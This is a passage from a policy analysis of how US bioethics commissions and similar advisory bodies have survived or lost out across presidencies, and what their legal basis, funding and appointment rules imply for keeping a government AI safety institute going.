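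With staggered terms, however, a president who inherits a slanted commission may have to wait years to appoint a majority, and one who inherits a balanced commission can use each vacancy to tilt it. The case for permanence is therefore stronger for bodies that only advise than for bodies whose approval is compulsory. A president can safely ignore bad advice, though the body still wastes money and attention, but a bad body with the power to block decisions can do real damage.

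### Which purposes need continuity

Brian and Cook‐Deegan argue that bioethics commissions have no single role, and they list eight purposes drawn from earlier reports by the Office of Technology Assessment and the Institute of Medicine. They do not say which of these purposes depend on continuity, but the commissions' history gives a rough indication.

| Purpose | What most needs to last | Reason |
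|---|---|---|
| Form a consensus or set out disagreements | Findings | The work ends in a report, though the body must survive long enough to finish it |
| Identify emerging issues | Body | New problems come without warning, and a new commission can take most of a year to start |
| Defuse controversy or delay a decision | Nothing | A temporary panel will do, and a new one may be more trusted |
| Propose regulations, guidelines or policy options | Findings, and the body until officials reply | Officials can ignore a closed commission |
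| Review how existing laws and policies work | Function | The rules stay in force after their authors have gone |
| Help judges decide cases | Findings | Courts can cite an old report |
| Educate professionals and the public | Findings | Readers need to be able to find the reports |
| Promote research across disciplines | Function | Researchers need steady grants more than a commission |

A body that proposes regulations may need to stay open for a year or two after its last report. The National Commission published its report on fetal research in May 1975, and by July the department had turned the recommendations into regulations. After the commission closed, the department began to ignore its legal duty to reply to recommendations. It proposed rules for research on people in mental institutions but never issued final ones, which the Office of Technology Assessment considered a breach of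 the law.

Funding for ethics research, by contrast, hardly needs a commission. From 1990 the NIH spent between 2.6 and 5 percent of its annual genome budget on grants to study the ethical, legal and social issues raised by genome research. The grants continued through years when the country had no working commission, but the program had no formal way of getting its results to policymakers.

The agency recommended a standing body to review controversial research proposals, since a difficult one can arrive at any time. It thought a fixed-term commission might be best for broad questions about medicine and society, and regarded single-topic panels as a last resort. Capron wanted the broad commission to be permanent too. The long gap since 2016 probably strengthens his case, because the agency had assumed that Congress would create another fixed-term commission when one was needed.

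The list of eight purposes does not include giving permission. Most commissions could not approve or refuse anything, so closing them did not stop anyone's work. The Ethics Advisory Board at HEW did have that power, and closing it stopped work that needed its approval.

### The Ethics Advisory Board and the blocked research

In the 1970s HEW adopted a rule against funding research on human in vitro fertilization (IVF), the fertilization of an egg outside the body, until an ethics board had reviewed the proposal. The same board could allow fetal research that exceeded the normal limit on risk. The National Commission had intended the board to permit worthwhile research that the fixed rules would otherwise forbid, according to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper commissioned by NBAC.

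Sources disagree about when the board existed. Brian and Cook-Deegan date it from 1974 to 1979, but the department did not charter it until December 1976. Cook-Deegan's earlier paper dates its operation from 1977, while the Institute of Medicine's *Fetal Research and Applications* (1994) puts its first meeting in 1978. It ended in 1980, so the best dates for its working life are 1978 to 1980.

The Ethics Advisory Board had thirteen members, eleven men and two women, according to Murray's *In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer*. James Gaither, a lawyer, chaired it. The board completed its report, *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), on May 4, 1979, less than a year after the birth of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF. It found some IVF research acceptable for federal funding under certain conditions, but the secretary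 never accepted its recommendations. The board issued only one waiver, for a study of fetal blood samples in diagnosing sickle cell anemia before birth, and approved no IVF applications.

The board ended partly because of a misunderstanding. In 1978 Congress created the President's Commission to hold a broad national debate, and persuaded the department to divert the board's money to it. The Office of Technology Assessment blamed policymakers for failing to see that the two bodies had different purposes. The President's Commission eventually got its money from another source, but in 1980 the department disbanded the board at the direction of the White House science office. Jimmy Carter was still president, so the election did not cause the block.

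The rule requiring the board's review stayed in force, so the department could not fund IVF research until it appointed a new board. Scientists knew this, and between 1980 and 1987 they held back more than 100 applications to the NIH. As Cook-Deegan explains, the block came from the executive branch's failure to set up a body that its own regulations required, not from a law.

The government almost fixed this in 1988. After a critical report and a House hearing, the department published a draft charter for a new board of 21 members with overlapping four-year terms. Nearly 200 people signed comments on it, and a clear majority were in favor. Otis Bowen, Reagan's health secretary, meant to sign the charter but left office first, and the Bush administration never created the board.

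An act of Congress of June 10, 1993, ended the legal effect of the review requirement. By then, the missing board had blocked federal funding for IVF research for about thirteen years. *Past Commissions*, a page on the Kass council's website, gives fifteen years, apparently counting from the 1979 report to the NIH's 1994 embryo research panel. Some accounts give a longer period because funding did not follow when the requirement ended. Applications began to reach the NIH that summer, BioWorld reported, but officials were uncomfortable funding the research without guidelines and set up the panel to advise them. Starting with the 1996 budget, Congress barred the NIH from funding research that creates or destroys human embryos. The Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health policy, treats all of this as one continuing moratorium. It is more accurate to blame the missing board only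 for the years to 1993, since a president and then Congress made the later decisions openly.

It is harder to say how much research a surviving board would have allowed to be funded. Hoke points out in *New Funds Possible For Embryo Research* that the block coincided with the presidencies of Reagan and Bush, whose administrations opposed abortion on the view that human life begins at fertilization. They might have filled the board with members who refused every application, or found another way to withhold the money. But a working board would have had to consider each proposal and give reasons, so leaving it empty let both administrations avoid a decision they would otherwise have had to defend.

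Private clinics carried on with IVF despite the block, using money from fees and donations. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment warned that the government had given up its most direct means of influencing how the field developed. The American Fertility Society used the board's 1979 report as background for its professional guidelines, so the findings stayed in use, but the board's review function ended when the board did. A fallback clause in the rule, naming another reviewer if the board ceased to exist, might have preserved that function.

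### Which arguments carry over to an AI institute

The argument from trust applies less to an AI institute than to a bioethics commission. A president who thinks an embryo has a right to life has little use for advice that starts from the opposite view. The same president can still use a test of whether a model helps people plan a cyberattack, even if a predecessor hired the testers, as long as others can repeat it. But deciding which dangers to test for is a political choice, and a new administration may fairly change it. The strongest democratic case is for letting elected officials reset an institute's priorities while its methods and records stay in place.

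The best reason for keeping more than an institute's findings is to keep its tests comparable over time. To know whether this year's models are more dangerous than last year's, staff need to give both the same tasks under the same conditions. If the institute closes for two years, developers may withdraw the older models before a successor opens, and nobody could then run the missed tests. A revived bioethics commission, by contrast, can still read its predecessor's transcripts.

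Keeping the same tests forever for the sake of continuity would also be a mistake, because a test that nearly every model passes no longer distinguishes between them. An institute can change tests and still compare new results with earlier ones by running the old and new versions on the same models for a while.

The Office of Technology Assessment's argument about learning also applies to institutes, probably with more force. A commission's members work part-time and return to their careers when it closes, whereas an institute depends on full-time specialists whom AI companies would gladly hire. After even a few months of uncertainty, it might lose people whom a successor could not easily replace. Its agreements with companies also depend on developers trusting its testers with unreleased models, and a new body would have to earn that trust again.

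These working relationships also make capture more likely. A bioethics commission can do its work even if an industry dislikes it, but an institute that tests models by voluntary agreement needs the companies' goodwill. As the relationship continues, the staff learn more and have more to lose by publishing an embarrassing result. Outside review of the institute's methods and published results would guard against this better than closing it at each election, because a new institute would depend on the same companies.

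The Ethics Advisory Board shows the risk of making an institute's approval compulsory. If a law required a government test before a company could release a model or sell it to an agency, its drafters would have to specify what happens when there is no tester. They could block the release, allow it, or name a substitute. The US AI center works by voluntary agreement, so if it closed, companies could go on releasing models without its tests. The IVF researchers had a strong interest in getting their board back, and a draft charter still took eight years. Developers who could release untested models would have less reason to press for the center's return.

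## Choosing the legal basis and securing the money

If a body is meant to outlast an election, its founders have to settle who will be able to end it, which in the United States depends mostly on how it was created. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order to Reduce the Number of Federal Advisory Committees* lists four ways to create an advisory committee: Congress can require it by law, Congress can permit an agency to create it, an agency can create it on its own general authority, or a president can order it. A law that merely permits a committee protects it very little, because the agency that chose to create it can also choose to close it. Of the 1,019 committees active in fiscal year 2017, Congress had required 542 and permitted 181, agencies had created 252 on their own authority, and presidents had ordered 44.

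For someone planning a new body, the choice comes down to four legal bases.

| Basis | Who can end the body | How fast | What it takes to set up | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | A day, or automatically after two years | A signature, a charter, members and a department willing to pay | Kass council |
| Department's own authority | The agency head, often at the White House's request | A day | The agency head's decision, a charter and members | Agriculture Department's fruit and vegetable committee |
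| Statute with an end date | Congress, or the date itself | Automatic on the date, slow before it | Votes in both houses, the president's signature and an appropriation | National Commission |
| Open-ended statute | Congress, by repealing the law or refusing money | One annual budget | The same | Office of Technology Assessment |

An executive order is the quickest way to start a commission. The Kass council first met within about two months of Bush's order, although NBAC went ten months without members after its order was signed. Bush's order also tied the council closely to HHS, whose secretary appointed the executive director. A later president can end such a body just as quickly, as Obama did with Bush's council.

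A department can create a committee without involving the president, but its members have even less protection. In February 2025 the Agriculture Department closed seven committees on one day, including one that advised it on fruit and vegetables. James Benson, a member of that committee and a sales director for a grape supplier, learned of the closure from an official he had never met. The department first told him it was ending every committee that no law required, and later cited the cost, which had been $81,000 the year before. His account comes from Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice* (2025).

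The US AI center also exists on a department's authority, though a bill in Congress would write it into law. Its staff work for the government, so it is not an advisory committee and has no expiry date, and it closes only if someone decides to close it.

Skipping the formalities of an advisory committee is a poor shortcut. In April 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked five outside researchers to review climate science without chartering them as a committee or announcing the group. Two advocacy groups sued, and a court ruled in their favor in January 2026 (Scientific American, *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, 2026).

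A statute with an end date gives members security while they work, since a president who dislikes them cannot abolish the commission alone. Setting up a commission this way is slow. Congress needed almost two years after the Tuskegee story broke to create the National Commission, and the President's Commission began work two years after Congress authorized it. When the end date arrives, supporters have to win another vote to keep the commission going, and opponents can end it by delaying that vote. The choice of date therefore matters. A four-year commission created in 2027 would still have two years left when a new president took office in January 2029.

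An open-ended statute has no expiry date, but it is the hardest legal basis to get because legislators who might accept a temporary commission may balk at a permanent one. Even with such a statute, Congress can refuse to fund the body in any year.

### The two-year clock

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, gives most committees a life of two years. A committee created by a president or an official ends at that point unless that person or a successor has renewed it. Each renewal lasts two more years, and there is no limit on the number of renewals.

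A committee that Congress created ends after two years unless a law provides otherwise for its duration. Even a committee with a longer life cannot work without a current charter, which must be renewed every two years, counted from the date of the act that created the committee. According to the General Services Administration's *Federal Advisory Committee Charters*, the charter goes to the agency head, the Library of Congress, the responsible committees of both houses and an office in the GSA. A department that opposes a statutory committee could probably stall it for some time by not filing the charter.

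The Kass council shows how the clock runs in practice.

| President Bush's action | Date he signed | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| Created the council | November 28, 2001 | November 28, 2003 |
| First renewal | September 17, 2003 | September 30, 2005 |
| Second renewal | September 29, 2005 | September 30, 2007 |
| Third renewal | September 28, 2007 | September 30, 2009 |

The first renewal moved the council's renewal date from its own anniversary to September 30, when presidents renew their committees together. These renewals fall in odd-numbered years, as inaugurations do, so every second one falls in the first year of a presidential term. The 2005 date did not harm the council because Bush had been re-elected. The next first-year renewal date came 253 days after Obama's inauguration. On September 29, 2009, Obama signed an order continuing other committees until 2011, but he had already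 dismissed the Kass council's members.

The same calendar will apply after the 2028 election. Trump's 2025 order in the Federal Register continues the latest batch of committees until September 30, 2027. Another two-year renewal would take them to September 30, 2029, 253 days after the inauguration on January 20. The government's fiscal year also ends on September 30, so a committee's authority and its host department's annual funding would run out on the same day.

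FACA does not require a committee to join the batch. A committee created in November 2028 would run until November 2030. The act also sets a deadline for renewal but no earliest date, so an outgoing president could try to renew a committee early, although it is unclear whether he could add the new two years to the time remaining. A successor could still revoke the order, but would have to act openly, as Obama did in 2009, instead of letting the committee expire, as Trump did in 2017.

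Presidents have kept renewing some advisory bodies for decades. Clinton created the Presidential Advisory Council on HIV/AIDS by executive order in 1995, the year he created NBAC, and Trump renewed it in 2025. The Committee for the Preservation of the White House came first on the renewal lists of Bush and Obama and on Trump's 2025 list. Trump also renewed advisory committees for two national monuments that Biden had set up six days before leaving office. The next president can decide whether to keep a body created by executive order, and presidents often keep those they don't object to. Bioethics commissions can seldom count on renewal because they deal with disputed subjects such as embryos and the end of life.

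### How long agencies last

In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), the political scientist David Lewis tested how much the legal basis matters using the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory with an appendix of abolished agencies. Of the 426 agencies he examined, all begun between 1946 and 1997, 251 had ended by the end of 1997 (59 percent, although the article gives 62). Scholars had long believed that agencies almost never end. Herbert Kaufman's earlier study had found only 27 endings among 421 agencies, but he had missed those that both began and ended between his two survey years, 1923 and 1973.

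Lewis did not count an agency as ended when it was renamed or moved to another department, so the US AI center would have survived both its renamings by his measure. He did count an agency as ended when it lost its identity and another office took over its work, which happens often. For example, when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, it gave the remaining functions to a new board.

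He used a Cox proportional hazards model. The hazard is the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has lasted until then, and the model treats each circumstance as multiplying that chance by a fixed amount:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the underlying risk at age t, each x records whether a circumstance applies, and each β measures its effect. For creation by statute, β is −0.73, and exp(−0.73) is about 0.48, so a statute roughly halves the risk. For an unfriendly president, meaning one from a different party than the president in office when the agency began, β is 0.52, which raises the risk by about two thirds. Multiplying the two effects gives 0.81, so in this model an agency with a statute is slightly safer under an unfriendly president than an agency without one is under a friendly president. The risk is greatest when one party controlled both the White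 House and Congress when the agency began and the other party now controls both, which Lewis estimated raises the risk by 236 percent.

Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, used nearly the same data to estimate lifetimes directly. Half of the agencies he had seen end, or followed to the close of the data, had been going for ten years or less. His model gives the probability that an agency survives to age t as

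S(t) = 1 − Φ((ln t − u) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ is 1.39, and u is the sum of the effects of the agency's features. For an agency with none of the features he measured, u is 2.26, and a statute adds 0.49. These estimates give the following chances of survival.

| Age | Created by executive action | Created by statute |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 74% | 84% |
| 8 years | 55% | 69% |
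| 15 years | 37% | 51% |

Over a single presidential term, a statute therefore makes a difference of about ten percentage points. Lewis reported a gap of 10 to 15 points at fifteen years, which agrees with the table, and 20 to 30 points at fifty years, which does not. The coefficient he published implies a gap of at most 14 points at any age, so the fifty-year figure is probably too high.

The model also gives the effect of other features on an agency's typical lifetime.

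| Feature | Typical lifetime multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Created by statute | 1.6 |
| Fixed terms for its leaders | 1.5 (weak evidence) |
| Limits on how many leaders one party may have | 3.2 |
| Budget exempt from ordinary White House review | 4.1 |
| Led by a board or commission | 0.5 |
| Its own line in the budget | 1.1 (no reliable effect) |

The result for boards is unfavorable for a commission, but fixed terms and party limits, which usually come with a board, more than make up for it. A separate budget line made no reliable difference, while exemption from White House budget office oversight made a large one. That last result should be read cautiously, because only 39 agencies were exempt and more than half were government corporations such as Amtrak, which are poor models for a small advisory body.

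Lewis thinks statutes work partly because they are hard to repeal and partly because Congress rarely wants to repeal them. The views of the middle member of Congress change slowly, whereas a new president can bring in quite different views at once. If a law limits the president's influence over an agency, the agency's policies should stay closer to what Congress accepts. Lewis assumed this rather than measuring it, because no measure of policy covers all agencies.

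A rival explanation is that Congress writes laws for agencies it already supports, in which case some of their longevity comes from that support. Lewis controlled for the type of work an agency did and for whether one party held both branches when it began, but he had no direct measure of its support. Kaufman had found no difference in survival between agencies with a statute and those without one. Lewis's evidence is better, though ten points is perhaps best read as the most a statute adds on its own. His data also leave out advisory commissions, so they are more relevant to the US AI center than to a bioethics commission.

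In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis argue that politicians end agencies only after learning about them, so the risk of closure does not simply fall with age, contrary to what scholars had supposed. They also found that large deficits make politicians less likely to end agencies, because closing one costs money. A young AI institute may therefore face a greater risk at its second election than at its first, and a government's claim that it is closing one to save money deserves some suspicion.

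Evidence from Britain supports this. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied the executive agencies that British ministers set up to run particular services, from 1989 to 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies their predecessors had created, especially those that drew a lot of press attention. Missing performance targets did not raise an agency's risk of being closed, and the replacements performed no better. Agencies that depended less on money from the annual budget were somewhat safer. This suggests that an agency cannot rely on good work alone to survive and also needs a legal and financial position that is hard to attack.

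### A law without money

The Office of Technology Assessment, whose 1993 review of bioethics commissions appears in the previous section, had nearly every protection on Lewis's list but still lost its funding in 1995. Congress created it in 1972 by an open-ended statute to advise members on new technology. Its director could serve a six-year term. Its board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party. Its budget did not pass through the White House.

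The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* reports that the agency's budget rose from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, its highest before adjusting for inflation. Republicans had just won control of Congress and promised to shrink the government. For 1996 Congress gave the agency $3.6 million for an orderly closure, and that funding ended in February. The House had already failed to appoint its members to the agency's board, perhaps the clearest early warning of the closure.

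Members who wanted to close the agency said that it duplicated the work of other bodies, and some had complained that it was slow or biased. It had produced about 750 studies and papers in two decades, and many members valued them. But a majority was able to close it by leaving it out of one budget, without repealing the law that established it, which is still in force.

Congress could revive the agency without a new statute. It would need only an appropriation, a new board and a new advisory council. In 2019 the House voted $6 million for this, but the final budget included no money for it. Thirty years after the closure, Representative Bill Foster was still complaining that Congress was not prepared to deal with complex technical issues, including artificial intelligence (Center for Study of Responsive Law [CSRL], 2026). Part of the agency's function survived at the Government Accountability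 Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. That office produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019 and then planned to expand its science staff from 49 analysts to 140.

A statute therefore needs a funding plan. One option is to place the body in a larger organization whose budget Congress will pass anyway, as the bioethics commissions were placed in HHS. This makes a small body less visible to hostile legislators, but the host's leaders may prefer to spend the money on something else. A separate appropriation is easier for supporters in Congress to defend but also easier for opponents to cut, which may be why Lewis found no reliable benefit from it. For a body that costs a few million dollars a year, it seems wiser to use a host department and set a minimum sum in the law, which Congress could remove only by a deliberate decision.

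Funding is a bigger problem for AI safety institutes than for advisory committees. Advisory committees cost so little that cutting them saves almost nothing, and their members often serve unpaid. An AI safety institute needs specialist staff and computing power every year, so even a flat budget can mean less testing.

### The cuts of 2019 and 2025

Presidents of both parties have ordered agencies to cut committees in bulk. Clinton told them in 1993 to end a third of the committees that no law required. By 1997 the total had fallen by a third, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the average remaining committee had eight more members and cost about $28,000 more, perhaps because agencies had merged committees. The number of committees with a basis in statute fell only from 444 to 422.

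Trump's 2019 order, *Evaluating and Improving the Utility of Federal Advisory Committees* (Federal Register, 2019), was similar. He signed it on June 14 and gave agencies until September 30 to end at least a third of the committees they had set up on their own authority. He also set a government-wide cap of 350 committees not required by law, above which an agency needed a waiver to create a new one. The order exempted panels that judge grant applications, committees that advise on the safety of consumer products, and independent regulators.

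The Congressional Research Service estimated that at least 144 committees would have to close, a third of the 433 that agencies had created or that Congress had permitted but not required. However, the White House order applies the one-third cut only to the 252 that agencies had created on their own authority, which would mean closing about 84. Agencies could also count committees they had closed since January 2017 toward the cut. Eos' *White House Order Shutters Some Key Advisory Committees* (2019) reports that the Smart Grid Advisory Committee, which had advised NIST, was among those closed. NIST now houses the US AI center.

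The 2025 cuts went deeper. In February, Trump ordered agencies to disband "unnecessary" committees. By the end of September, Bloomberg Law counted about 160 closures, including six made by Biden's administration before it left office. That was 15 percent of all committees, against an average of 39 closures a year since 1997. Agencies had usually created more committees than they closed, about 47 a year, but the new administration had created only six. An agency's support did not guarantee that a committee would survive if the White House wanted it closed. Nearly a third of the closures went against the advice of the agency concerned. The Transportation Department, for instance, wanted to keep a committee on the dangers of lithium batteries in aircraft but lost it in April.

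Science and health lost the most committees. HHS closed 77 in 2025, more than a quarter of its total, after closing two the year before. The National Science Foundation closed 14 of 52 and NASA 6 of 11. These figures come from a *Nature* analysis republished by Scientific American. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2026) separately found that 27 percent of active science committees had closed within six months. Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) reports that a member of a long COVID committee learned by email that it had ended "effective immediately", a few months after she joined.

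Congress had created more than 580 of the committees that existed in 2025, and agencies could not disband many of these on their own. This did not ensure that the committees were used. NIH leaders did not convene the Scientific Management Review Board, which Congress had mandated, in a year when they cut thousands of projects and reorganized the agency. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of many committees and left about a dozen with no members. In April 2026 the White House dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which Congress had set up in 1950 to oversee the National Science Foundation. A spokesperson said a Supreme Court decision had raised constitutional doubts about how the board's members took office.

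A statute keeps the seats in existence, so a later president can fill them without going back to Congress. This matters because rebuilding a closed committee takes a long time. Glen Staszewski, a law professor at Michigan State University, told Bloomberg Law that FACA's requirements for new committees would slow any future president who wanted to restore the lost ones. FACA was meant to keep advice open and balanced, but it also makes committees easier to close than to create.

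Some former members of closed committees have continued their work independently rather than wait for a president to restore the committees. After the Commerce Department closed the Census Scientific Advisory Committee in March 2025, its members formed an independent version and published recommendations. This keeps the expertise together at no cost to the government, but officials have no duty to listen to the group or share unpublished data with it.

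### France and New Zealand

France's National Consultative Ethics Committee, which began in 1983 under President François Mitterrand, has lasted longer than any American bioethics commission. Capron reports that later presidents appointed new members as terms ended or seats fell vacant, and that the committee had published more than 120 reports by 2017.

Mitterrand created the French committee by decree, and Parliament gave it a basis in law only in 1994, so for eleven years a government could have ended it without a vote. Capron cites its long life as proof that a standing body can rise above politics. It probably helped that the president, either house of Parliament, government departments, universities and members of the public can all bring it questions, because a president who abolished it would be taking something away from many other people. The American commissions answered mainly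 to the president, and few others had reason to miss them. A planner who cannot get a statute at first could copy the French sequence by starting with an order, letting many people use the body, and asking for a law once it has supporters.

New Zealand's Bioethics Council, Toi te Taiao, closed in 2009, a few months after the National Party replaced Labour in government. The government called its work redundant and unnecessary, according to Summer Johnson's post for Bioethics Today. A new government in New Zealand can close committees and normally has the votes in Parliament to repeal laws, so a statute would have protected the council less than it would a similar body in the United States. A statute for Britain's AI Security Institute would have the same weakness.

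New Zealand ministers justified closing their council by arguing that others could do its work, as members of Congress had when they closed the Office of Technology Assessment. This argument is easy to make against any body that only gives advice, because universities and academies also give advice. An institute that tests unreleased AI models can rebut it more easily, as long as companies do not give outside testers the same access.

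## Appointing members and directors who serve under two presidents

A law can preserve a commission's seats, but it does not determine who fills them after an election. The National Commission kept the same members when Carter succeeded Ford in 1977, because they served until it closed. The President's Commission is the only US bioethics commission on which a new president replaced most of the members while its work continued.

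### The President's Commission under Carter and Reagan

The founding law, *42 USC 300v*, gave the President's Commission eleven members with four-year terms. To stagger the terms, it gave four of the first members three years and three others two years. Anyone who filled a seat mid-term served only the rest of that term, which kept the schedule intact. A member whose term had expired could stay until a successor took office.

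Carter announced his eleven choices in July 1979, and they took their oaths the following January. Two left within months because the law barred full-time federal employees from serving. One was running a veterans' hospital, and the other had taken a job at the Justice Department. Carter replaced both.

Reagan became president in January 1981 and made no appointments to the President's Commission for a year. Its final report, *Summing Up* (1983), records that the three-year terms ended in July 1982, so the two-year terms had probably run out in July 1981. The members with two-year terms kept working until Reagan named successors on January 25, 1982. He also filled the seat of Mathilde Krim, a cancer researcher who had resigned. He named four more members in July, and from August 12, 1982, his appointees held eight of the eleven seats.

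At least five of the commission's nine reports came out after that date, including its most influential, on life-sustaining treatment. Morris Abram, the lawyer Carter had appointed chair, and Capron, the executive director, both served to the end. The law set most of the commission's subjects, and the commission had chosen the main additional ones before Reagan's appointees arrived. Reagan first asked Congress for $2.2 million to run the commission for the fifteen months to the end of 1982. Congress provided about $1.7 million, which had to last the eighteen months until the commission closed.

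The President's Commission had four physicians among its eleven members when Reagan took office and seven by August 1982. It lost its sociologist and its health economist while it was still writing a report on access to health care. Gray (1995), who worked for both the President's Commission and the earlier National Commission, thinks in *Bioethics Commissions* that the National Commission drew its strength from its members, who stayed together and often dined together, while the President's Commission drew its strength from its staff. Only three of the 21 people who served on the President's Commission were there throughout, and one staff member said it never had a "family" feeling.

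The report on access, published in March 1983, caused the sharpest disagreement. It concluded that society is ethically obliged to ensure everyone can get an adequate level of care, at a cost shared fairly. *Health Equity, History, and a New Presidential Bioethics Commission* (Kolbe and Fins, 2022) recounts that three of Reagan's appointees threatened not to sign because the report seemed to them to favor national health insurance. One of them, the neurosurgeon Thomas Ballantine, did withhold his signature. The story comes from a history by Albert Jonsen, a Carter appointee whom Reagan had replaced, so the objectors might have told it differently.

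Kolbe and Fins blame political division for the report's small influence, but Reagan's administration was very unlikely to act on a bolder report either. The report did fairly well by Capron's test of whether a draft can persuade newcomers, since two of the three objectors signed it.

### How quickly a new president fills the seats

Counted from July 1979, the members' terms gave Reagan three seats to fill in July 1981, four in July 1982 and four in July 1983. No seats would have opened in July 1984, because the new terms starting in 1981 would have run until July 1985. Members and presidents both served four-year terms, so the pattern would have repeated for every later president.

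The table gives the number of seats, out of eleven, that a new president can fill by the end of each year in office. It counts reappointments as filled seats and, except in Reagan's row, assumes that nobody leaves early.

| Arrangement | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President's Commission terms, counted from July 1979 | 3 | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| Seats Reagan actually filled | 0 | 8 | Closed | Closed |
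| The same staggered terms, counted from July of an election year | 0 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Four-year terms that all end together, counted from July 1979 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Members serve at the president's pleasure | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Under the 1979 schedule, a new president gains a majority in the middle of his second year. If Carter's members had started their terms a year later, Reagan would not have gained a majority until the middle of his third year. A founder who wants continuity should therefore consider when terms start as well as how long they last.

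When all members' terms end together, the start date determines when a new president can replace them. If such terms had been counted from 1979, Reagan would have had Carter's commission for two and a half years and then been able to replace all of it at once. If they had ended in the first summer of his presidency, he could have replaced it almost immediately.

With longer terms, a president takes longer to appoint a majority. If a commission has N seats and evenly staggered terms of T years, a president fills about 4N/T seats in one presidential term. For eleven seats and seven-year terms that is 6.3, so the president would reach a majority just before the next inauguration. With eight-year terms it is 5.5, so presidents would alternately fill five seats and six. The drawback is that some members would serve for eight years, and a former member of the National Commission thought its ideas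 were going stale after four.

### The committee that Congress could not fill

Congress gave the president no role in the next bioethics body, the Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee. A Biomedical Ethics Board of six senators and six representatives chose its members. *Bioethics Committees and Commissions*, an encyclopedia article, traces this design to the board that oversaw the Office of Technology Assessment. The new board took more than two years to appoint the committee, which first met in September 1988, less than a week before it was originally due to expire.

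Disagreement over abortion caused much of the delay. According to Hostetler's *Split on Abortion Delays Bioethics Panel*, the board at first appointed only the committee's twelve experts because its members could not agree on the two seats reserved for citizens without special expertise. This held up a report to Congress on fetal research. The board eventually chose all fourteen members, but the committee met only twice before the board deadlocked again, according to the website of the President's Council on Bioethics (the Kass council). Wolf and colleagues explain that the second deadlock was over a single vacancy. The committee lost the use of its money, and its term ran out in 1990 without a report.

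The board's even split, which gave each party a veto, cannot be the whole explanation, because the Office of Technology Assessment worked under an equally divided board for two decades. Most of the Office's subjects did not require members to take sides on abortion, whereas fetal research was one of the committee's first assignments.

One empty seat should not have stopped the committee's work. The National Commission carried on without replacing two members who died in office. The President's Commission could do business with seven of its eleven members and hold hearings with fewer. The law could have required the committee to continue as long as it had a quorum, or let a named official fill any seat that the board left empty for, say, ninety days.

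### The members replaced in 2004

Two members of the Kass council, the cell biologist Elizabeth Blackburn and the ethicist William May, lost their seats in early 2004, and three new members joined. Critics took Blackburn's removal as punishment for disagreeing with Kass. According to a hostile blog post on the council's demise, Kass was responsible for her removal and for the choice of like-minded successors. Kass said he had not known the new members' views.

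Kass had proposed all seventeen original members, so it is hard to believe that he had no say in choosing the new ones. But his original choices were closely divided over the moral status of the embryo, which suggests that he did not want a compliant council. His reply also concerns only the new members. It does not address whether Blackburn left because of her opinions, and the president did not have to give the public a reason for her departure.

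Under Bush's order, members whose terms had expired kept their seats only until the president named successors. He could therefore drop some members and keep others without formally dismissing anyone. Reagan replaced far more people, but the law had already set when each term would end, so his choice of whom to replace was less open to suspicion. He could still have reappointed those members, however. A fixed schedule of terms protects a commission from selective removal only if presidents usually reappoint everyone who is eligible or usually reappoint no one.

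### What protection from removal is worth

The law creating the President's Commission did not limit the president's power to remove members, so Reagan may have been free to dismiss Carter's appointees on his first day. Obama later dismissed the whole Kass council. For some other bodies, Congress allowed removal only for cause, meaning misconduct or failure to do the job.

The five members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, serve seven-year terms, and the law allowed a president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying that keeping them did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, but the Supreme Court suspended her reinstatement while it considered the case.

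On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be free to remove anyone who uses that power on his behalf. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed Congress to protect Federal Trade Commission members from removal without cause.

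The decision concerned the Federal Trade Commission, which writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, so it may not apply to a body that only gives advice. Roberts accepted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, and he cited an earlier case that treated investigating and informing as possible aids to Congress's own work. A bioethics commission mostly investigates and informs, so a law protecting its members from removal might survive. But the Court declined to say where executive power ends, so founders cannot be sure it would. The White House had dismissed the whole National Science Board even before the ruling. If a court struck down a commission's protection, the commission would probably survive, because the Court usually removes only the invalid clause.

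Courts enforce even valid removal protections slowly. Slaughter waited fifteen months for a final ruling. William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, died before he won, and his heirs collected his back pay. A member of a commission with a two-year charter could win in court after the commission had closed.

The ruling creates a harder trade-off for AI safety institutes, which probably cannot have both the power to stop a company and protection from the White House. Roberts wrote that an agency uses executive power when it enforces a law against private parties. The US AI center now relies on voluntary agreements. If Congress let it block the release of a model, the president would have a much stronger claim to control its director.

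Congress could avoid the president's removal power by placing a commission in the legislative branch, as it did with the Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee. The commission would then depend on congressional leaders and risk the kind of deadlock that ended that committee.

### The safeguards that remain

*Long terms* now protect members largely to the extent that a president chooses to respect them. They still have some value, because a president who wants a majority early has to dismiss members openly instead of waiting for their terms to end. But they did not keep Slaughter in office, even though her agency's terms were among the longest in government.

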